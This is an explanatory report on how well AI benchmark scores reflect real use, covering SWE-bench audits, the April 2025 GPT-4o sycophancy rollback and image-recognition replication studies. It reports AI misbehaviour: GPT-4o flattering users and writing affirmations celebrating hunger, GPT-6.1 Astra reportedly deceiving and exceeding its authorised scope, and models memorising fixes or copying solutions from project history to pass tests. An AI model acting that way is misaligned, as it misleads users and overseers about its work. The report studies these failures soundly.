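Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 of the human patches that the projects had originally merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which makes 100% equivalent to the human patches. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score. Before it, the difference was 35 points. The averages behind these two differences follow from simple algebra:

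| | Average of the five models |
| --- | --- |
| Patches that passed the benchmark's tests | 58% |
| Patches the maintainers would accept | 23% |
| The same, adjusted for the human baseline | 33% |

A reader who took the 58% as the share of issues a model could resolve would have overestimated that share nearly twofold, judging by the maintainers' verdicts. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment. The averages in the table imply a slightly lower rejection rate, about two in five.

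The adjustment depends on only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's published margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap also ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, and with only one or two reviewers per project, it's unclear whether the projects or the individual reviewers account for the difference. The tests clearly overstated how many patches were ready to merge, but a buyer can't simply subtract 24 points from another model's score.

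The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not resolve the issue, some because they broke unrelated code, and others for poor quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. These problems became less serious in newer Claude models. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected most of the additional passing patches for quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality.

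METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a pull request after the maintainers comment. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The reviewers also lacked the automatic checks they normally see, and they may have recognised some human patches that their projects had merged years earlier. If so, the 68% is too high, which makes the models look worse than they should.

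*SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) found a similar problem using automatic checks, based on real review comments, instead of human reviewers. The agents received the requirements in advance. Of 644 patches that passed the ordinary tests, 221 (34%) did not meet the reviewers' requirements. The share may be lower in everyday work because Li built the tasks around such requirements, but a strict or inconsistent reviewer can't explain the failures.

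### Faulty patches that pass

Some of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected did not work, which means the tests were too weak. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this problem across the Verified set in *SWE-ABS*. They wrote tests for code that the original tests did not reach. They also generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them.

The new tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring systems. The leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that all 30 systems changed rank. A buyer who used the original ranking to choose between two close competitors may therefore have picked the weaker one.

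Earlier checks found fewer faulty patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review in which 12.75% of an early GPT-4 agent's patches were wrong but passed, and a study of three later systems in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. Stronger tests should find more faults, but they can also reject good patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues had to revise their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests depended on details of the original human solution. If Yu and colleagues missed any other tests with this problem, the 20% figure is too high.

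### Working patches that fail

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or the tests. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

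OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks it audited (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the issue did not mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous problems. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the full set of 500, but OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives a lower estimate of 5% to 10% for the full set.

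A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how a test can be too strict. Part of pylint draws diagrams of a program, and a user filed an issue because the diagrams left out the data types the programmer had declared. The developer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentioned, and the test file loads that function by name. An agent that draws the diagrams correctly but names its function `get_type` will fail, because the test file stops with an error before checking any diagrams.

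If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that limit. Further gains could then come largely from guessing or remembering what the flawed tests required.

### Remembered fixes

OpenAI found evidence of such memory in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests required an option called `edit_only` that was not explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had probably introduced this option around version 4.1, which evidently came from the model's training data.

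This is contamination, and a benchmark built from public code is especially prone to it. To look for more, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every Verified task for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce details of some tasks.

In one case, Gemini received only a task's identification number. The task was to fix a bug that let people register usernames ending in a line break. The fix changed the end of a search pattern from `$`, which allows a final line break, to `\Z`, which does not. Gemini reproduced the old pattern, the new one and the exact line numbers of the change.

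OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recall or how many points recall added to its score, but it found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues had looked for contamination by comparing scores on tasks from before 2023 with scores on later tasks, and found little difference for most models. But these models solved under 5% of the tasks in either period, so the comparison could hardly have revealed an advantage from memorization.

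### Why METR found only one wrongly rejected patch

METR's study seems to contradict OpenAI's audit. The maintainers in the study reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a patch for only one issue (3.7%). If OpenAI is right about the 82 tasks, unfair tests should have been much more common among the failures. A model that scores 60% on Verified fails 200 tasks. If these include all 82 flawed ones, 41% of its failures are on tasks with flawed tests or descriptions.

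OpenAI's figure counts tasks on which a correct patch could fail, while METR's counts issues on which an actual patch failed and deserved to pass. A patch for the pylint task, for example, may use the wrong function name and also draw the wrong diagrams, in which case METR would not count its failure. The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR also required more than working code. If a flawed test rejects a patch that works but is badly written, the maintainer rejects it too, and METR records no error by the test.

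The samples also differ. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed, which is a good way to find unfair tests. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, not from a random draw, and covered only three of the 12 projects. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

METR's main result holds despite this uncertainty. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. If they accepted 19% of these patches instead, the adjusted gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate would shrink from 24 points to about 12.

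### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Deng and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, designed Pro to avoid several of Verified's problems. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and the human-written solutions change 107 lines on average. People added missing requirements to the task descriptions, including the names of any functions the tests use.

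To reduce contamination, Deng and colleagues chose public projects whose licences require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. They expected AI companies to avoid training on such code. They also bought private code from start-ups and kept it secret. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held back for later checks and 276 use the start-ups' code.

The models scored much lower on the private code. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but 15.7% of the start-ups' tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. The models may have remembered some of the public tasks, but the start-ups' code may also have been harder to work with, and the two effects can't be separated using these scores. Either way, the lower figure was the better guide for a company that wanted to use an agent on its own code.

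In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, explains that it also replaced SWE-bench Verified with Pro on its public dashboard to get a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, after the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of these tasks, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

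Some tests were again too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

But the top score of 80.3% shows that agents can also pass broken tasks. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that solves only the sound ones scores at most 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. A model can pass a broken task if the test checks too little, or if the model guesses or remembers a hidden requirement or finds the answer somewhere. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models had copied the solution from the project's version history.

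Two other projects found many flawed tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes a repaired version of the benchmark. Its developers collected 119 publicly reported problem tasks and revised 102, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to rate the tests and kept 461 of the 731 tasks, though the threshold for keeping a task was a matter of choice. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't check whether the three efforts found the same flaws. He wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail.

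### Which flaws lower a score and which raise it

| Flaw | Effect on the score | How common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test requires an unstated detail | Too low | 49 of 138 hard Verified tasks |
| The test checks features missing from the description | Too low | 26 of 138 hard Verified tasks |
| The test checks too little | Too high | 20% of passing patches on Verified; 4–9% of public Pro tasks |
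| The model remembers the fix | Too high | Unknown |
| The fix is in the project's history | Too high | Unknown |

OpenAI's audits were better suited to finding flaws that lower scores than flaws that raise them. For Verified, the company examined tasks that a model often failed, which would tend to leave out tasks whose tests are too weak, because a model usually passes those. Its audit of Pro also looked at weak tests, and the engineers marked them as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, more than twice as many as the AI agents did.

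The two kinds of flaw can partly cancel out. If Yu and colleagues' stronger tests are correct, the leading system on Verified properly solved 62.2% of the tasks, not 78.8%. If it also wrote correct patches for all 82 tasks in OpenAI's list and failed them only because of the flaws, its true score would be 16.4 points higher, at 78.6%. The true score could therefore lie anywhere between about 62% and 79%, and it could differ for another system with the same reported score.

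Even a score free of both errors would measure only whether the code works. METR's maintainers also cared whether they could read and maintain it.

### Developers' speed with AI

A company that buys a coding assistant usually wants its developers to get more done. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI made experienced open-source developers faster. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers had substantially overestimated how much AI would help them.

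The result surprised many people because the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of the Verified tasks on their own. But a benchmark does not count the time a person spends on the agent. Suppose a developer needs T minutes to fix an issue herself and c minutes to instruct the agent and check its patch. If the patch is acceptable with probability q, and she starts again when it is not, the average time with AI is

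c + (1 − q) × T

This is shorter than T only if q is greater than c / T. With T = 60 and c = 20, the agent has to succeed more than a third of the time. She would need about 45 minutes per issue at the 58% that METR's five models averaged on the tests, saving a quarter of her time, but about 60 minutes at the maintainers' adjusted 33%, saving nothing. In practice, a rejected patch may still be a useful start, or she may waste more time trying to repair it. METR says only that the gap between the test results and the maintainers' decisions makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

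The 19% figure is out of date for current AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second METR experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

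Becker and colleagues consider these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If she withholds the tenth task from the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

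The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off other developers. Some participants ran several agents at once, so METR could not properly measure their time on each task. Becker and colleagues conclude that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that their data are very weak evidence of how much.

### Newer agents in use

Later evidence also points to rapid improvement. The full title of a November 2026 METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that users of the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight.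 The pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't be used to update the 19% figure.

In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays a part in about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, the terminal emulator he maintains. He writes that within a year AI fixes went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right.

A merged patch may still need fixing. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds that a pull request later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of human pull requests needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. The agents may have worked on different kinds of tasks than people did, so the comparison does not prove that their code was worse for the same task. The agent that wrote the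 original code also wrote about 70% of the later fixes, which reduces the burden on people.

Benchmarks with automatic graders leave out human review, which can limit what companies gain from coding agents. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so human review became the bottleneck.

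Newer benchmarks try to avoid the flaws in SWE-bench's borrowed tests. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 tasks and a grader for each, including conditions under which a maintainer would refuse to merge the code. Nearly half of the tasks come with alternative, lazy and deliberately deceptive patches, which the grader must classify correctly before the task is used. This checks that the tests are neither too strict nor too weak. Pigott keeps 76 of the tasks private to limit contamination. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but these scores do not predict success on ordinary work because Pigott selected the tasks to be difficult for current models.

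Engineers also use coding agents differently from how benchmarks test them. Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, examined 4,782 sessions between software engineers and an agent. In a third of them, the engineer sent at least three messages, and these longer sessions moved between planning, code changes, review and questions about the code. When Titov split 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into several steps to imitate this, the agents' costs roughly doubled, but the share of tasks they solved did not consistently change. A company that budgets from single-request benchmark runs could therefore pay about twice what it expected for the same results.

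## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

A company with millions of users can give a new model to some of them and compare their reactions with everyone else's, so it doesn't have to rely on benchmark tasks that may differ from real requests. OpenAI did this in April 2025 before it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The users who tried the new version liked it, but OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

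### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, and in much more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early reactions over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

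A language model is sycophantic when it tries to please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI wrote that the update not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In a mild example from the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a more disturbing example from Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

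### The evidence before launch

OpenAI's engineers had built many versions of the update. They kept a handful with the highest scores on tests of intelligence and safety, then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. According to four employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Experienced staff also chatted with each new model before launch, in what the company calls "vibe checks".

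| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline benchmarks | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly requests from malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |
| Expert testers | The model's manner in conversation | Some found it slightly off |

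A model can become more flattering while also getting better at maths and no more helpful to criminals, so the update could still do well on benchmarks and safety tests. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on users who wanted to cause harm. The person with the café idea meant no harm, and the fault was in the model's encouragement.

No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI knew of the problem. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related behaviour, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but this work was not part of the launch procedure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and that some experts were astounded that OpenAI did not have one.

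A test for sycophancy can be simple. A tester could submit the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and ask for a mark out of ten. If the model gives the plan an 8 when it is presented as the user's and a 4 when it is presented as a stranger's, the model is being sycophantic, even if the user likes the answer.

### Users' approval in training and in the A/B test

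OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and each has a weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

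In a simplified, invented example of how this can happen, a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid or a flattering reply.

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score from the main reward signal | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Score from users' ratings | 0.60 | 0.70 |

If users' ratings have a share w of the total weight and the main signal has the rest, the flattering reply earns the higher reward when

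0.65(1 − w) + 0.70w > 0.70(1 − w) + 0.60w

which is true when w is greater than one-third. Now suppose two proposed changes would each move 20% of the weight to users' ratings. With either change alone, training still favours candour. With both, w is 40% and training favours flattery. OpenAI had tested the changes in its update individually, and each had looked beneficial. The real changes also involved memory and fresher data, so the actual mechanism was probably messier than this.

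The A/B test then measured users' approval again. Suppose 70% of ratings for the flattering version are positive and 60% for the candid one. With 1,000 ratings of each, the margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points, so the flattering version clearly wins. A million ratings would make the win more certain but would not show that flattery caused it.

The training signal and the A/B test were therefore not independent evidence. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, a test of approval would count the flattery as an improvement. Suppose a more useful update and a merely more flattering one would each win 80% of such tests. A win would then give the company no reason to believe the update was more useful rather than merely more flattering.

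The A/B test also measured things such as how often people returned to ChatGPT, but flattery can raise that too. It also measured reactions over a short period. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who is told that his café idea is brilliant can give a thumbs-up immediately, but he will learn that the advice was bad only after he has signed a lease.

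The test may have measured users' immediate preferences correctly. The complaints after launch came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so they don't show that most people disliked the update. The participants were real users asking their own questions, so the test avoided many of the ways a benchmark differs from actual use. Its weakness was construct validity, because OpenAI treated users' approval as a measure of whether the model served them well.

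### Numbers against testers' impressions

Some testers had misgivings about the update, but its scores were good, and OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. The company later described this decision as "the wrong call". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' "vibe checks". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) criticises OpenAI for giving more weight to measures of user satisfaction than to potential harm.

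Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of that team said HH had felt off, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going.

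Both accounts could be true if the discussion happened outside the formal testing. The difference matters because a vague sense that something is off is hard to weigh against a clear A/B result. If staff had named the problem, the company could have tested for it before launch with a few dozen questions.

Even a vague objection can be more informative than another good approval score. Suppose testers object to 20% of useful updates and 60% of sycophantic ones. An objection then triples the odds that an update is sycophantic. But if testers object to nearly every update, a company that always listens to them will release almost nothing. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't tell how much weight these doubts deserved.

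### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch procedure and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches over such problems on the basis of testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try certain models early, improve its benchmarks and A/B tests, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

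The first published results came three months later in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the safety tests for its next main model. It includes a sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. The standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052, which is 64% lower, and the version that reasons at length before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, GPT-5 gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

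This is good evidence that OpenAI started to measure the behaviour, and the results from fixed messages and live traffic roughly agree. But the live figures are relative, and the system card doesn't give the underlying rates. A 69% fall could be from 10% of responses to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. This could recreate the earlier problem, because a model that learns to satisfy a grader may keep any flattery the grader doesn't recognise. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, raises the concern that such training will make sycophancy subtler and therefore more dangerous in the long run, though it describes subtler flattery as a large improvement for now. Tests by people who had no part in designing the training score would help to establish whether the training reduced sycophancy or only made it harder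 to detect.

Some outside evidence is encouraging. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns over long conversations. Detecting mental health problems is a narrower ability than resisting sycophancy in general.

OpenAI then added tests for related risks, including emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts, after which responses that fell short of the company's standards became 65% to 80% less common.

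OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no separate section on sycophancy, but it reports tests in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model. In the test for emotional reliance, 99.5% of the previous model's messages complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 96.3% of the new model's, though the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on real users, and it said it would investigate the disparity after launch.

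As in April 2025, OpenAI launched a model when one source of evidence looked worse than another. This time it had a test for the risk, and it also checked live conversations for undesirable responses. Such a check is much more useful than a count of thumbs-up ratings. It is more reassuring the more conversations OpenAI reviewed, but the system card does not give the number.

Commercial pressure to please users also continued. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to that message set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

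### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking with them. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions.

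OpenAI gave up a model with commercial promise. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. In May 2025, OpenAI had written that it used its deception evaluations mostly to track progress, not to block launches directly. The cancellation is therefore strong evidence that bad results on tests of a model's behaviour can now stop a release.

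It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would handle another case like HH differently, because GPT-6.1 Astra failed formal tests, while HH had good numbers and only the testers' impressions against it. The reasons for the stricter standard may also have little to do with sycophancy, since a model that works without supervision can do more damage by exceeding its instructions than a chatbot can by flattering a user.

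### Quick withdrawal and the users who found the fault

One reading of the GPT-4o episode is that OpenAI's process worked. OpenAI reduced the problem within three days of completing the release and restored an earlier version soon after. It then published an account that Willison (2025) compared to a good postmortem of a service outage. No set of tests can anticipate every fault, as OpenAI also argued, so a company needs to notice problems after launch and be able to reverse an update.

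The other reading is that OpenAI used its customers as testers without telling them what to look for. It had expected the update to be subtle, and its release notes did not describe the changes in enough detail. A slower release would have exposed fewer people. If OpenAI had given the update to 1% of its weekly users that weekend, about five million people could still have noticed the flattery.

The second reading is more convincing because the withdrawal removed only the most obvious problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, partly to keep its gains in maths, science and coding, but GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Since March, he had been receiving puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them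 as no person ever had.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases don't establish how often sycophancy was the cause, and most of them probably involved other versions of the model, because the withdrawn update was in use so briefly. Users noticed the update's flattery within days because it was so blatant, but the earlier version that OpenAI restored remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

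## How well scores carry over across many models

Studies that test many models at once generally find that scores fall on new data, sometimes steeply, while the order of the models changes much less. These studies give a better idea of how often a good score misleads. The failures described so far can't show this, because each was noticed when something went wrong.

### Rebuilt tests of image recognition

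ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to compare image models. By 2019 researchers had tuned models against the same test photographs for almost a decade, so the scores might have come to reflect quirks of those photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set of 10,000 images. They took the images from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images.

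Every model did worse on the new tests. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. These are five of the more than 60 ImageNet models:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
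| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A simple formula predicts the new accuracy well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

Each point gained on the old test came with a gain of roughly 1.1 points on the new one. If later models had improved only by adapting to the old photographs, they would have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

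*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains how this happened. Recht's team had tried to match the difficulty of the two sets by the share of workers who accepted each image's label, but had asked only about ten workers per image. A label that 60% of people would accept still has a one-in-six chance of being accepted by at least eight workers out of ten. The pool of candidate photographs probably contained many doubtful images, and some got into the new test by luck. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, the workers accepted 85.2% of the labels in the original set and 80.7% in the new one. Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

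This makes the models look more reliable but their scores more fragile. A difference in the photographs that careful researchers had overlooked changed accuracy by about eight points, and a deployer's own photographs may well differ more from those in the benchmark.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle is a website where companies and others post prediction problems as competitions. Contestants submit predictions for a whole test set, but until the competition ends they see only their score on the public part. Their score on the rest, which is kept private, decides who wins. If contestants adapt their models too closely to the public part, their private scores should be noticeably worse than their public ones.

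Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They found little sign of overfitting to the public test data, and the effects were usually smaller than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had tiny test sets or a split that was not random. In a competition on decoding brain activity, for instance, the organisers split the recordings by person. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that public and private scores generally moved in parallel, although both varied considerably.

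This is good evidence that repeated use of a test set does less damage than many researchers feared. It is of little use for predicting performance in new settings, because the two parts usually come from the same source. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that distribution shift may be the more pressing problem. They also warn against reading much into small differences in rank. When many entries have nearly the same score, chance can reorder them, just as the first and fourth ImageNet models, 0.4 points apart, changed places.

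### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied larger changes of setting. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data. In most comparisons, the points lay close to a straight line once they stretched both axes near 0% and 100%, so a model that was more accurate on familiar data was usually more accurate on new data too.

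For 162 models that classified satellite images from 2002 to 2013, the line accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on images from 2016 to 2018. For models that identified animals in automatic camera pictures from new locations, it accounted for 88% of the variation among those first trained on ImageNet and 54% among those that were not.

One medical dataset did not fit the pattern. Models that detected tumours in tissue samples with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged at a new one from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and accuracy at the familiar hospitals did not predict which models would stay accurate despite those differences.

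Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the straight lines are largely a product of how researchers choose their tests. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains the problem with pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. Suppose model A recognises animals by their shape and is right 85% of the time on any background. Model B also uses the background, and is right 95% of the time with the usual background but only 60% with others. If the new test shows only cows on other green farms, it can't expose B's reliance on grass, so B scores higher on both tests and the pattern holds. If the new test includes enough cows on beaches, A scores higher on it.

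Salaudeen and colleagues worked out mathematically when a change of setting will reveal such a shortcut, and showed that the straight line then disappears. Most of the leading datasets they audited still had the line, which suggests that those datasets do not test for harmful shortcuts. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the pattern can also break when training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can then have lower accuracy on new data.

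The criticism is a convincing reply to anyone who takes the straight line as proof that shortcuts are rare. It does less to weaken the claim that the line describes ordinary changes, such as newer satellite images. A benchmark chosen because it breaks the pattern can show that a ranking may reverse, but not how often deployers meet such conditions. Even where the line holds overall, it may fail for a large part of the data. Salaudeen and colleagues later studied widely used benchmarks and found that this part sometimes made up more than half of the new data.

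### A correct ranking and a useless level

A buyer needs the ranking to choose between models, but deciding whether to use any of them depends on how accurate they will be on the buyer's own data. Suppose a photo agency wants software to tag its pictures, and correcting errors costs so much that the software pays for itself only if at least 75% of the tags are right. If the agency's pictures differ from the benchmark's in the same way as those in the rebuilt ImageNet test did, the formula above gives the software's accuracy on them.

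| | Benchmark accuracy | Accuracy in use | Worth using at 75%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 83% | 72% | No |
| Model B | 80% | 69% | No |
| Model C | 77% | 65% | No |

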